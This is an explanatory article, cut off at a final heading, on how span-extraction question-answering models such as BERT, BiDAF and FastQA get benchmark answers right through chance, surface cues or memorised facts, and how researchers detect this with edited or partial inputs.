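# Lucky guesses in extractive question-answering benchmarks: how they arise, how they are detected, and how they are removed from scores

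## Span-extraction benchmarks and the ways an answer can be right by luck

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a model receives a passage and a question, and answers with a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. The positions of the first and last words define the span. A benchmark for the task is a fixed set of passages, questions and stored answers, plus a scorer, a small program that compares each of the model's answers with the stored one. The model's score is the share of its answers that match, and people take it as a measure of how well the model reads.

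A model can give the stored answer without reaching it from the supporting evidence, meaning the sentence or sentences that make the answer correct. It may choose arbitrarily, follow a surface cue that happens to point to the right answer, or recall a fact from its training without using the passage. Answers reached in these ways are spurious correct answers, and the scorer marks them right because it checks only whether they match the stored answer. "Lucky guess" is the everyday name for an answer that came from an arbitrary choice or a surface cue.

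### The task as SQuAD set it

Much of the early work concerns the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the most prominent pages of English Wikipedia, split them into paragraphs, and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. In a typical pair, the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer, taken from a paragraph on weather, is the single word "gravity". To keep questions from echoing the passage, the researchers told workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting. At least two more workers marked an answer to each question used for testing, because people disagree about where a span should begin and end.

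How does a model choose a span? *BERT* (2018), the paper on the Google language model of that name, gives the recipe that many later systems followed. The model turns each word i of the passage into a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers that encodes the word in the light of the question and the surrounding text. Training for the task adds only two further vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The dot product S·Tᵢ scores word i as a possible first word, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

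Pᵢ = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

The same formula, with E in place of S, gives the probability that a word is the last in the answer. A span from i to j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Stanford's *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021), a course handout, multiplies the start and end probabilities instead, which ranks the spans identically, and limits spans to 15 words by default.

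A model that picks the highest-scoring span from a finite list of candidates always returns an answer, however poor the best candidate is. This is not a problem on SQuAD 1.1, the version behind the original public leaderboard, because every question has an answer in its passage. It is a serious problem when the passage does not state the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) observed in *Know What You Don't Know* that extractive systems make "unreliable guesses" in such cases, and they added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0.

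The scoring rule also encourages guessing. Under the official rules for version 1.1, a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining, the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models read equally well, the one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will on average score higher than the one that leaves a blank.

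### What the scorer compares

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) uses as its opening example the SQuAD question "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage comes from the Wikipedia article on the James Bond film *Spectre*. Its first sentence dates the attack to November 2014, which is the right answer, and mentions the confidential e-mails that the hackers released. The next sentences cover memos about the film's production and a statement from Eon Productions.

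Suppose a model returns "In November 2014". The official script, which Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* reproduces, first converts both strings to lower case and strips out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match then asks whether the two strings are identical. They are not, since the word "in" survives the clean-up, so exact match is 0. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Two of the model's three words occur in the stored answer (precision 2/3) and both words of the stored answer occur in the prediction (recall 1), so

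F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

If a question has several stored answers, the script keeps the best score among them, then averages over all questions. Wrong answers can receive partial credit. For example, a model that writes "November 2015" when the stored answer is November of another year still gets an F1 of 0.5 for the month.

Both measures compare only strings. The dataset records where each stored answer begins, but according to Hugging Face's *SQuAD metric* (2020), a widely available wrapper for the official script, the computation ignores those positions. This is a little strange, because BERT's training objective rewards the correct start and end, so a model is penalized in training for choosing the wrong "1976" but gets full marks for it in the test. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) reports that, in examples prepared from a system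 that finds its own passages, the model sometimes chose the correct answer in the wrong context. The researchers discarded those cases and gave no rate, saying only that they were less common than other problems.

String comparison also errs in the other direction, by rejecting good answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people judge 1,288 answers from eight language models, which write out their answers instead of pointing at positions in the passage. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while a language model acting as judge reached about 0.85. Such a judge rejects fewer good answers, but it still accepts answers that were right by luck, because it checks only whether the prediction means the same as the stored answer. It often did best when it wasn't given the passage.

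This matters mainly because scores are high. By late 2018, an ensemble of BERT models had reached 87.4% exact match and 93.2% F1 on SQuAD 1.1, compared with 82.3% and 91.2% for people. The best entry on Stanford's leaderboard, from 2021, scored 90.6% and 95.7%. The human scores also come from string comparison. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answer against the others' and attributed most mismatches to nonessential words, as in "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". Whether a model that outscores people also reads better than they do depends on how it arrived at its matching answers.

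### One right answer, several causes

A careful reader of the Sony passage connects "get into the e-mail system" with the hackers who released the e-mails, then answers with the date given for that event. A model can arrive at the same two-word answer in at least three other ways.

A chance hit occurs when a model has no good grounds for any span, or has several near-ties, and its arbitrary choice happens to be right. Such an answer would often change on a rerun. A trained span model gives the same output every time for the same input, so rerunning it has to mean training it again from a different random seed. For a language model that samples its words, a rerun can mean drawing another answer. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates how much predictions can change while the score stays the same. The same pretrained model, fine-tuned with two different seeds,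 scores 60% both times, but the predictions overlap on only 20% of the items. The tasks there are general language-understanding tests, not span extraction, and not all unstable answers are guesses, but this is the pattern to expect where chance hits are common.

Repeated trials are a natural check for lucky guesses. For multiple choice, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing blindly among five options has a 0.2¹⁰ chance, about one in ten million, of getting a question right in all ten trials.

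In a shortcut hit, the model follows a surface feature that happens to lead to the right span. Repetition does not help against this, because the cue gives the same answer every time. For example, "When" calls for a date, and the Sony passage contains only one, so a model can find it without using the rest of the question. Sugawara and colleagues found that their baseline, a standard neural model of the period, still answered "November 2014" when they cut the question down to its first word. With only "When" to go on, the model could not have used the question's mention of hackers. This result does not show whether the same model used the other words when it had the full question.

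A memory hit is a correct answer recalled from training. The attack on Sony Pictures was world news, so a large language model has very likely seen its date many times in training and may be able to answer without the passage. Such an answer isn't really a guess, because it is based on something the model learned, but it doesn't show that the model can find the answer by reading.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's written reasoning against the source text, documents the same thing in current models. A model falls back on world knowledge partway through its reasoning, and its final answer is correct because that knowledge agrees with the stored answer. Of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended on the right answer. This figure also includes traces where the model slipped and then corrected itself from the passage, so it doesn't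 measure how often world knowledge led to the right answer.

On the Sony question, the cue, the memory and the supporting evidence all lead to the same two words, so the unaltered question cannot show which of them a model used. A model can also combine them, in which case it may not make much sense to look for a single cause of its answer.

### Why blind chance is small and informed guessing is not

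Answers can be right by luck in this format, even though there are no answer options to choose from and a blind guess rarely succeeds. A passage of 150 words, about the SQuAD average by Sugawara and colleagues' count, contains 1,455 spans of up to ten words: 150 one-word spans, 149 two-word spans, and so on down to 141 ten-word spans. A model picking one of them at random would hit a given span about 0.07% of the time.

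Rajpurkar and colleagues measured a random-guess baseline on SQuAD 1.0. It scored 1.1% exact match on the development set and 1.3% on the test set, with F1 of 4.1% and 4.3%. These scores are higher than guessing uniformly among all spans would give, because the guesser chose only from phrases that a grammatical parser marks as units, a much shorter list that still contains 77.3% of the correct answers. A guess could also match any one of several stored answers. Even so, blind chance adds only about a point to an exact-match score in the eighties or nineties, which is too little to worry about.

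If the model uses the word "When" to consider only dates, its chance of guessing the right answer in the Sony passage rises from 0.07% (one in 1,455 spans) to 100%, because the passage contains only one date. With two dates, the chance would be 50%. In general, if a cue narrows the choice to c candidates that include the right answer, a random pick succeeds with probability 1/c, regardless of how many spans the passage has. The accuracy of any formula that subtracts expected luck from a score therefore depends on the list of candidates it assumes.

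Dates are the easiest answers to guess. Dates and other numbers make up about a fifth of SQuAD's answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues remark that these categories usually offer "only a few plausible candidates". Their baseline, a logistic regression over word and grammar features, reached 72.1% F1 on dates, 46.5% on common noun phrases and 34.3% on clauses, while people scored 93.9%, 88.3% and 84.5%. The gap between the model and people therefore grows from about 22 points on dates to about 50 on clauses. This fits the idea that having few candidates helps the model, but does not prove it, because most dates and numbers are also single words, with no boundaries to get wrong. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, acknowledges that many systems exploit the expected answer type, and presents SQuAD's wide mix of answers, including long phrases, as a defence. This defence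 is only partial, as it does not address the Sony question.

### A meaning of "comprehension" that a test can use

Saying that a model answered "without comprehension" is useful only if comprehension has consequences that someone can check. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, suggest asking whether a model produces its output by valid means rather than whether it understands. They define a system as competent at a task if it gets the answers right, relies mainly on information that a competent human would also find relevant, and keeps doing so when the material changes in ways that would not trouble a human. They add the last condition because a model could have memorised both the answers and the way to find them for a limited set of examples.

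In practice, this means that the answer to an extractive question must depend on the supporting evidence and change when that evidence changes. The form of the change matters, as two edits to the Sony passage show. The first only replaces "November 2014" with "March 2012". The second also moves "November 2014" to the sentence about Eon's statement, so that both dates are present. Idealised models would respond as follows.

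| What the model goes by | Answer after the date is replaced | Answer after the old date moves to another event |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | March 2012 | March 2012 |
| The cue "any date will do" | March 2012 | Either date |
| Memory | November 2014 | November 2014 |
| Arbitrary choice | Any span | Any span |

Simply replacing the answer in the passage exposes models that answer from memory, but not models that rely on the date cue. *COFFEQA* (2026), which builds training data for question answering, has a language model make this replacement wherever the old answer occurs and leave the rest of the passage unchanged. Ray Choudhury and colleagues went further in 100 examples they altered by hand. They inserted a sentence that supplies a new answer and kept the old answer in the passage as a competing candidate, so that a model that just picks the most frequently mentioned name could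 not get both versions right.

Real models are less consistent than even the memory row suggests, since a model may answer from the passage under one wording and from memory under another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 language models a false statement, for instance about a country's capital, and measured whether they gave the stated answer or the memorised one. Wrapping the false claim in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the probability of the stated answer in every model. The median increase was 0.19, with a range from 0.01 to 0.57.

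This criterion is convenient because a grader can judge whether an answer is supported without knowing whether it is right. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) shows this with language models that can call tools to look things up. The experiment pairs each visible prompt with two hidden states of the world, one in which the model's unsupported answer is correct and one in which it is wrong. Of 64 cases that needed more evidence, 21 ended in an unsupported answer, and 11 of those were right by accident. The roughly even split comes from the design, so it doesn't measure how often lucky guesses occur in ordinary use. A rule that used only the visible evidence flagged all 21 unsupported answers. Fetching the missing evidence then corrected the 10 wrong answers and provided support for the 11 lucky ones, which did not change.

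It is harder to say exactly where a shortcut ends and reading begins. A model that picks the date closest to the words "hackers" and "Sony" would pass both edits in the table, and a hurried human reader might do much the same. Only a further edit, such as adding a decoy sentence with the same words and a different date, could catch it. A pass therefore shows only that the model handled the particular edits someone chose to test.

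## Surface cues that lead a model to the right span

Studies of SQuAD and similar datasets have identified several surface cues that can lead a model to the right span without careful reading. The main ones are the type of answer the question calls for, the words the question shares with the passage, and the answer's length, position in the passage, and distance from the nearest question word. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2023 and concerns models trained to extract spans.

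### Answer type and shared words

The first words of a question usually indicate the expected answer type. "Who" indicates a person and "when" a date, while the noun after "what" or "which" gives the type, as in "what year". The Sony passage has only one date, but when a passage contains several spans of the expected type, the model needs more than the type to choose between them.

The sentence that answers a question tends to repeat some of its wording, but shared words alone are a weak guide to the exact span. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried a baseline that kept only phrases from the sentences with the most words in common with the question, then used word matching again to choose among those phrases. It reached 20.2% F1 on SQuAD's development set. Their logistic regression chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time but scored only 51.0% F1, so most of the difficulty lay in choosing the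 right words within the sentence. The expected answer type helps with that choice.

### A model built from two cues

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, examined how well these two cues work together. Their example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in numerous palaces and churches. It then lists some of the best examples, with years in brackets: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A careful reader has to combine the two sentences to see that the bracketed years show when each was built.

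Their simplest model does nothing of the kind. It considers every span of up to ten words and gives each one two scores.

The type score, g_type, measures how well the span fits the kind of answer requested. The model turns the question word ("When") into a vector. It makes another vector for the span from its first word, its last word, the average of all its words, and the averages of the five words on either side. A small neural network compares the two vectors and returns the score.

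The context score, g_ctxt, measures how many question words surround the span. The model looks at windows of 5, 10 and 20 words to the left and to the right, and averages two features over each window. One feature is 1 for a word that occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The other gives partial credit for related words and more weight to words that are rare in the passage. This makes twelve averages (two features, three window sizes, two sides), which the model multiplies by learned weights and adds up. The total for a span from word s to word e is

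g(s, e) = g_type(s, e) + g_ctxt(s, e),

and the span with the highest total is the answer. The researchers call this a bag-of-words model because averaging throws away most of the word order.

On the St. Kazimierz question, a well-trained type score should be higher for the three date ranges than for anything else in the list, so the context score has to separate them. Counting each date range as one word, the five words to the left of 1688–1692 include the question words "St.", "Kazimierz" and "Church". The five words to the left of 1677–1696, the Wilanow dates, include no question words, but the five to their right include the same three. The two ranges would tie if both sides had equal weight. The model can break the tie because it learns separate weights for left and right, and in lists like this one a name comes before its dates. Weissenborn and colleagues state the rule more simply,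 as a preference for spans close to important question words, which also gives 1688–1692 because it comes directly after "Church".

Their second model, FastQA, keeps the two ideas but takes word order into account by running a recurrent neural network over the passage in both directions. Each passage word has the same two features for whether it matches the question. FastQA has no interaction layer, which most rival systems used to compare every passage word with every question word. A variant, FastQAExt, adds one. The table gives scores in percent on the test sets, except for the bag-of-words model's SQuAD scores, which are percentages on the development set.

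| System | SQuAD F1 | SQuAD exact match | NewsQA F1 | NewsQA exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model | 56.2 | 43.8 | 36.6 | 24.1 |
| Match-LSTM | 73.7 | 64.7 | 48.0 | 33.4 |
| Dynamic Coattention Networks | 75.9 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Bidirectional Attention Flow (BiDAF) | 77.3 | 68.0 | – | – |
| r-net | 77.9 | 69.5 | – | – |
| FastQA | 77.1 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 41.9 |
| FastQAExt | 78.9 | 70.8 | 56.1 | 42.8 |

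The bag-of-words model beats the logistic regression on SQuAD but trails the best systems by about 20 points of F1, so type and nearby words are not enough. FastQA matches much more elaborate systems, and on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN news stories, it beats the earlier results by more than seven points. Much of its performance comes from the matching features. A plain recurrent network without them scored 58.2% F1 on SQuAD's development set, and adding only the yes-or-no feature raised this to 71.8%.

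FastQA's good score doesn't show that it follows the heuristic, since a recurrent network could learn something better. Weissenborn and colleagues therefore checked a sample of its answers by hand. The heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct answers (88%), and applying it plainly accounted for about 35 of 55 errors (64%). The errors are stronger evidence, because careful reading and the heuristic often lead to the same right answer but seldom to the same wrong one. In one passage, Fresno's record high temperature dates from July 8, 1905 and its record low from January 6, 1913. Asked for the date of the record low, FastQA gave the date of the record high. Both answers are dates, as the question requires, and the words "record" and "Fresno" don't distinguish between them. The samples were small, however, and the people judging them had proposed the heuristic.

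### The same strategy in other teams' systems

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, tried to work out what strategy would produce the pattern of successes and failures of six systems near the top of the SQuAD leaderboard (single and ensemble versions of BiDAF, ReasoNet and FusionNet). They called a question easy if all six systems matched a stored answer exactly, and hard if none of the six gave even a partly matching answer. Of the 10,570 development questions, 5,874 (55.6%) were easy and 429 (4.1%) were hard.

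They worried that people who look only at errors will blame whatever they themselves find difficult about the passage, even if the systems do just as well on other passages with the same difficulty. So they turned each suspected cause into a feature that a program could compute, and checked whether a simple classifier could use it to separate easy questions from the rest. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen easy question above a randomly chosen one from the rest. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

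Standard measures of how hard a text is for people to read scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The number of question words within ten words of the answer scored 0.60, and the distance from the answer to the nearest cluster of question words scored 0.59. When the answer was a named entity such as a person, place or date, 72.1% of questions were easy, compared with 44.4% for other answers. For dates alone, 83.4% were easy. The share of easy questions also fell as the passage mentioned more entities of the same type as the answer, as would be expected if the systems were choosing among candidates.

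From this they inferred a four-step strategy: work out which types of answer the question allows, collect the spans of those types, rank them by how many question words are nearby and how close those words are, and return the top one. This is the same as Weissenborn and colleagues' heuristic. Rondeau and Hazen doubt that the systems carry out these steps literally, and other factors may also matter, since all the features together reached only 0.71. But some errors are hard to explain without such a strategy. One question asks when Roman numerals will again denote the Super Bowl number. The correct answer is "Super Bowl LI", but all six systems returned June 4, 2014, the only date in the passage and the day the league announced that it would suspend the numerals.

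Rondeau and Hazen suspect that so crude a strategy works on SQuAD because of how crowdworkers wrote the questions. A worker who has a dense paragraph in view and no real need for information will tend to find a sentence that states a fact and turn it into a question. One SQuAD passage describes a commutative ring as "an algebraic structure where addition, subtraction and multiplication are defined". The question asks for the name of an algebraic structure "in which addition, subtraction and multiplication are defined". All six systems got it exactly right, although the passage is about abstract algebra. Workers were told to use their own words, but evidently they did not always do so. Rondeau and Hazen say they cannot confirm this explanation, because nobody asked the workers why they chose their questions.

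### Position, length and distance

A cue can also be unrelated to the question, such as the answer's position in the passage. In SQuAD, 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only these questions and tested it on the whole development set. It scored 37.5% F1, while the same model trained on a random sample of the same size scored 85.1%. The first model had learned to look for answers in the first sentence, so it scored 85.8% on questions with answers there and 12.1% on the others.

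When the researchers shuffled the sentences of each training passage, so that answers no longer came first, BERT recovered to 81.9%, which showed that the training questions hadn't caused the low score. The researchers also saw the effect in NewsQA, where training only on first-sentence answers gave 28.0% F1 and training on an equally large set of other answers gave 56.2%.

This experiment shows that a model will pick up a strong position cue in its training data, but not that models trained on ordinary SQuAD rely on position. Ko and colleagues' results suggest that BERT doesn't. When trained on the full set, it scored 88.7% on first-sentence answers and 88.6% on the rest.

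The evidence that answer length leads models to the right span is weaker still. SQuAD answers are mostly short, and about 95% of them fit within the bag-of-words model's ten-word limit, so preferring short spans helps. But this preference only narrows the set of candidates. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression lost half a point of F1 when they removed its length features, which also counted the words on either side of the span. Models and people both do worse on long answers, probably because the boundaries are harder to agree on. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) compared accuracy on questions with shorter and longer answers and found that most models depended on length about as much as human annotators did.

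The evidence is stronger for distance from question words. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, define d as the signed distance in words from the answer to the nearest word in its sentence that also occurs in the question. It is negative if that word comes before the answer, positive if after, and zero if inside. Ignoring brackets, d is −1 for the St. Kazimierz dates and +2 for the Wilanow dates. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored between 90% and 92.5% F1 when the nearest shared word was one or two words away, and about 82% when it was three or more words away.

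Distant answers could simply be harder, so the researchers also trained BERT only on questions where the shared word comes before the answer. F1 fell only from 90.3% to 88.4% on test questions with the shared word immediately before the answer, but from 92.5% to 71.6% on those with the shared word immediately after it, because BERT had learned to look for answers after the shared word. The smaller training set of 33,256 questions explains little of this drop, since training on Ko and colleagues' even smaller random sample lowered BERT's score by only 3.6 points overall.

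### Why training favours cues

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right span, regardless of how the model found it. If a cue and careful reading both lead to the answer, training favors neither, so the result depends on which the model learns first.

Testing whether a model relies on a surface cue requires questions that differ only in whether the cue works. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built two synthetic datasets of such pairs from SQuAD. Each pair has a shortcut version, which a model can answer using a cue, and a challenging version, which requires the model to recognise a paraphrase.

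The first dataset, *QWM-Para*, concerns answer type and has 7,072 pairs. The researchers took questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation from English to German, then Chinese, then back to English. They dropped a question if more than a quarter of its content words still appeared in the answer sentence, so that word matching would not help. The challenging version keeps the full passage, while the shortcut version deletes the sentences with rival candidates. For example, one question asks when Luther graduated. The full passage gives the years he entered university and received his master's degree, so the model must connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version deletes the sentence about entering university, which leaves the year of his master's degree as the only candidate.

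The second dataset, *SpM-Para*, concerns word overlap and has 8,514 pairs. The researchers chose questions that share at least three quarters of their content words with the answer sentence, then paraphrased that sentence so that the overlap fell to a quarter or less. The challenging version contains only the paraphrase, and the shortcut version contains the paraphrase and the original sentence. A hand check of 80 questions found 76 answerable. The intended shortcut worked in 36 of 40 shortcut versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable challenging versions needed the paraphrase.

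BERT learned the shortcut versions faster. On *QWM-Para*, it reached 90% F1 on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the challenging versions. It also needed less capacity. When the researchers masked part of BERT's last layer, 96 unmasked units were enough to reach 91% on the shortcut versions, while the challenging ones took 384. However, deleting sentences also shortens the passage, which could make the questions easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the cue. The second dataset showed a similar pattern even though its shortcut versions are the longer ones.

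A model's performance on challenging questions depends partly on how many of its training questions are shortcut versions. BiDAF scored 69% F1 on challenging test questions when trained only on challenging versions, but 55% when 90% of its training questions were shortcut versions. Early in training, both BiDAF and BERT improved quickly on shortcut questions and more slowly on challenging ones. With only 10% shortcut questions in training, BiDAF's gap between the two peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model began to learn paraphrases. With 90%, its score on challenging questions stayed roughly flat.

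Once a cue answers most of the training questions, a model gains little from learning to recognise paraphrases. Suppose every challenging question has two candidates of the right type, and a model has learned to use only type. It correctly answers all the shortcut questions and half of the challenging ones. If 90% of the training questions are shortcut questions, it is already right 95% of the time, and learning to recognise paraphrases can add only five points. If 10% are, it is right 55% of the time and can gain 45 points. The training loss follows the same pattern. It is the average of −ln p over the questions, where p is the probability given to the right answer. Guessing evenly between two candidates gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the average loss still to be removed is 0.07 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

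Ko and colleagues' attempt to repair their first-sentence model fits this account. During training, they combined BERT's predictions with a fixed guess that the answer is in the first sentence, so BERT had little to gain from learning the position cue itself. They removed the guess at test time. The best version of the method learns how heavily to weight the guess for each question. It raised F1 from 37.5% to 81.6% without changing the biased training questions, which shows that those questions already contained enough to learn from.

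Models also learn some cues more readily than others. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) trained models on questions that could be solved by any of three cues: the answer was in the first sentence, it was in the sentence that best matched the question, and it was the only span of the right type. The models then did best on questions where only the position cue worked. But position was also the easiest cue to discourage models from using. When trained on 5,000 SQuAD questions, BERT did equally well on questions with and without the position cue once 70% of the training answers lay outside the first sentence. About 68% of answers in the full SQuAD training set lie outside the first sentence, which may be why Ko and colleagues found no position gap there.

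For word matching and type matching, BERT did better on the questions where the cue worked with almost every data mix. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that rebalancing the data is not enough for these two cues. They may be right, but part of the gap would probably remain even in a model that read well, because a question with only one candidate of the right type is easier for any reader.

### When a cue is legitimate evidence

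One objection is that it seems unfair to call a model's answer lucky when the model used the same cues a sensible reader would. "When" does call for a date, and the words next to "St. Kazimierz Church" are the right place to look for the church's dates. A reader who ignored both cues would read worse. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that human readers often skim to save effort, and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students.

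*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) quotes the position, held by some researchers, that in language understanding "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". It contrasts this with the older causal sense of "spurious", which covers only correlations that have no direct causal explanation. Under the stricter position, a dataset is flawed if the word "when" by itself makes a date more likely to be the answer. This seems too strict, because no sensible set of questions could avoid that correlation.

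Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a better way to classify features, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. Both are low for a film's title in a review, because changing the title doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. A model should ignore the title but use "not", which misleads it only if it ignores the other words that matter.

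Their examples come from judging the sentiment of reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but the distinction also applies to extractive questions. Position is like the film title, since moving the answer sentence to the end of the passage usually leaves the answer unchanged. Answer type is like "not", since changing "when" to "who" changes the right answer, but the palace list contains three date ranges, so type alone doesn't identify the answer. Shared words can be like either. Replacing "hackers" in the Sony question with a synonym doesn't change the answer, but replacing "St. Kazimierz Church" with "Wilanow Palace" does.

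Relying on answer type or word overlap is a fault only when the cue would give the same answer even if the passage no longer supported it. If the dates of Wilanow Palace and St. Kazimierz Church were swapped, the heuristic would return the church's new dates, as a careful reader would. But if the original passage were rewritten so that the bracketed years were those in which each building stood empty, the heuristic would still return 1688–1692, even though the passage no longer gave the church's construction dates. The heuristic uses the evidence about which dates belong to which building but ignores what the dates mean.

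People may well use a close grammatical match between question and passage when there is one, but they appear to depend on it less than the early models did. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how much the grammar of each question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. As the difference grew, the logistic regression's F1 fell, while human F1 stayed level.

To check whether a model relies too heavily on a cue, a researcher has to hold the cue fixed and change something else, and that change may introduce a new difficulty. Joshi and colleagues used two tests of the same cue, high word overlap between two sentences. In both tests, the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 56.2% on one test and 93.6% on the other. The harder test contained constructions, such as certain passives, that were rare in the model's training data,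 so some of the model's failures may have come from unfamiliar grammar and not from the cue.

FastQA may not have used a shortcut to reach the 44 of 50 correct answers that fit the heuristic. As with the Sony question, only changing the inputs could show which of these answers it would have given regardless of the evidence.

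## Tests that hide part of the question or passage

A partial-input test takes the cut that Sugawara and colleagues made to the Sony question and applies it to a whole dataset. The tester hides something a reader would need and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, it probably found the answer some other way and may do the same with the full input, so its correct answer on the full input is suspect too.

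Researchers can train a model on complete questions and passages and hide part of the input only at test time, or they can train a new model on the partial input. The first method tests the original model, but on input unlike its training data. The second removes this mismatch but tests a different model, so it shows how much of the dataset can be solved without the hidden text, but not how the original model answers.

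### Keeping the first words of the question

Sugawara and colleagues trained BiDAF, one of the systems in the FastQA comparison, on several datasets and tested it on only the first four, two or one words of each question. The Sony question becomes "When did hackers get" at four words and "When did" at two.

They also looked at where each answer appears in the passage. A program reduced the question's words to their stems, so that "hacker" would match "hackers", and dropped common words such as "the". It then counted how often the remaining words occur in each sentence. The sentence with the highest count is the "most similar sentence". For the Sony question, this is the first sentence, which also contains the answer.

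A question belongs to the hard subset if the passage sentence most similar to it does not contain the correct answer and BiDAF scores zero when the question is cut to its first two words. All other questions belong to the easy subset.

The table shows the results, in percentages, for SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA and QAngaroo. TriviaQA pairs questions written by trivia enthusiasts with Wikipedia articles. Each QAngaroo question consists of a relation and a name, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", rather than a full sentence.

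| | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | QAngaroo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, full question | 67.9 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Exact match, first four words | 30.7 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 43.6 |
| Exact match, first two words | 14.0 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 42.6 |
| Exact match, first word | 7.0 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 42.0 |
| Share of questions with the answer in the most similar sentence | 76.3 | 46.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Exact match on those questions | 71.4 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 41.7 |
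| Exact match on the other questions | 56.6 | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Share of questions in the hard subset | 15.7 | 30.0 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| Exact match on the hard subset | 38.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 2.3 |

On SQuAD, two question words are enough for an exact match on only 14.0% of questions. Even if BiDAF also answered all of these correctly when given the full question, they would make up only about a fifth of its correct answers. By the same calculation, the share could be as high as a third on TriviaQA, almost half on NewsQA and 97% on QAngaroo. The datasets differ partly because their questions differ in length. Two words are about a sixth of an average SQuAD question, a quarter of a NewsQA question and more than half of a QAngaroo question.

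QAngaroo is still the clearest failure, because BiDAF loses only 1.8 points when it is given only the relation. It hardly uses the name of the person or thing the question is about, which also explains its score of 2.3% on the hard subset. Answers in QAngaroo are almost never in the most similar sentence, so the hard subset consists almost entirely of questions that BiDAF got wrong when given only two words. Giving it the full question seldom changes its answer, so it still gets nearly all of them wrong.

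Keeping only the sentence most similar to the question is a weaker test of luck, because a correct answer can still come from understanding that sentence. Sugawara and colleagues cite an estimate that 92% of answerable SQuAD questions need only one sentence. When the researchers deleted the rest of the passage, BiDAF's score on questions whose answer was in the remaining sentence rose from 71.4% to 73.3% on SQuAD and from 42.9% to 52.8% on NewsQA, so the deleted text had been lowering its score. Where an answer depends on several facts, a tester can hide one and keep the others.

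BiDAF scored 38.7% on SQuAD's hard subset, while the figures in the table imply about 73% on the easy questions. The hard subset over-represents questions that BiDAF had already failed in shortened form, which would lower its score there in any case. The 38.7% is therefore not an estimate of BiDAF's reading comprehension with lucky guesses removed.

The easy subset may also contain simpler questions. Sugawara and colleagues checked 30 questions from each subset by hand, without knowing which subset a question came from. After they excluded ambiguous questions and those with only one candidate answer, matching words was enough to answer 13 of 22 easy SQuAD questions but only 5 of 23 hard ones. Background knowledge was necessary for 5 of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones. On NewsQA, word matching was enough more often for hard questions than for easy ones. In QAngaroo, 13 of the 30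 hard questions had no reasonable answer in the passage, so a model can fail a "hard" question because the question is bad. The researchers warn against simply deleting the easy questions, since this could introduce new biases.

### Training without the question or without the passage

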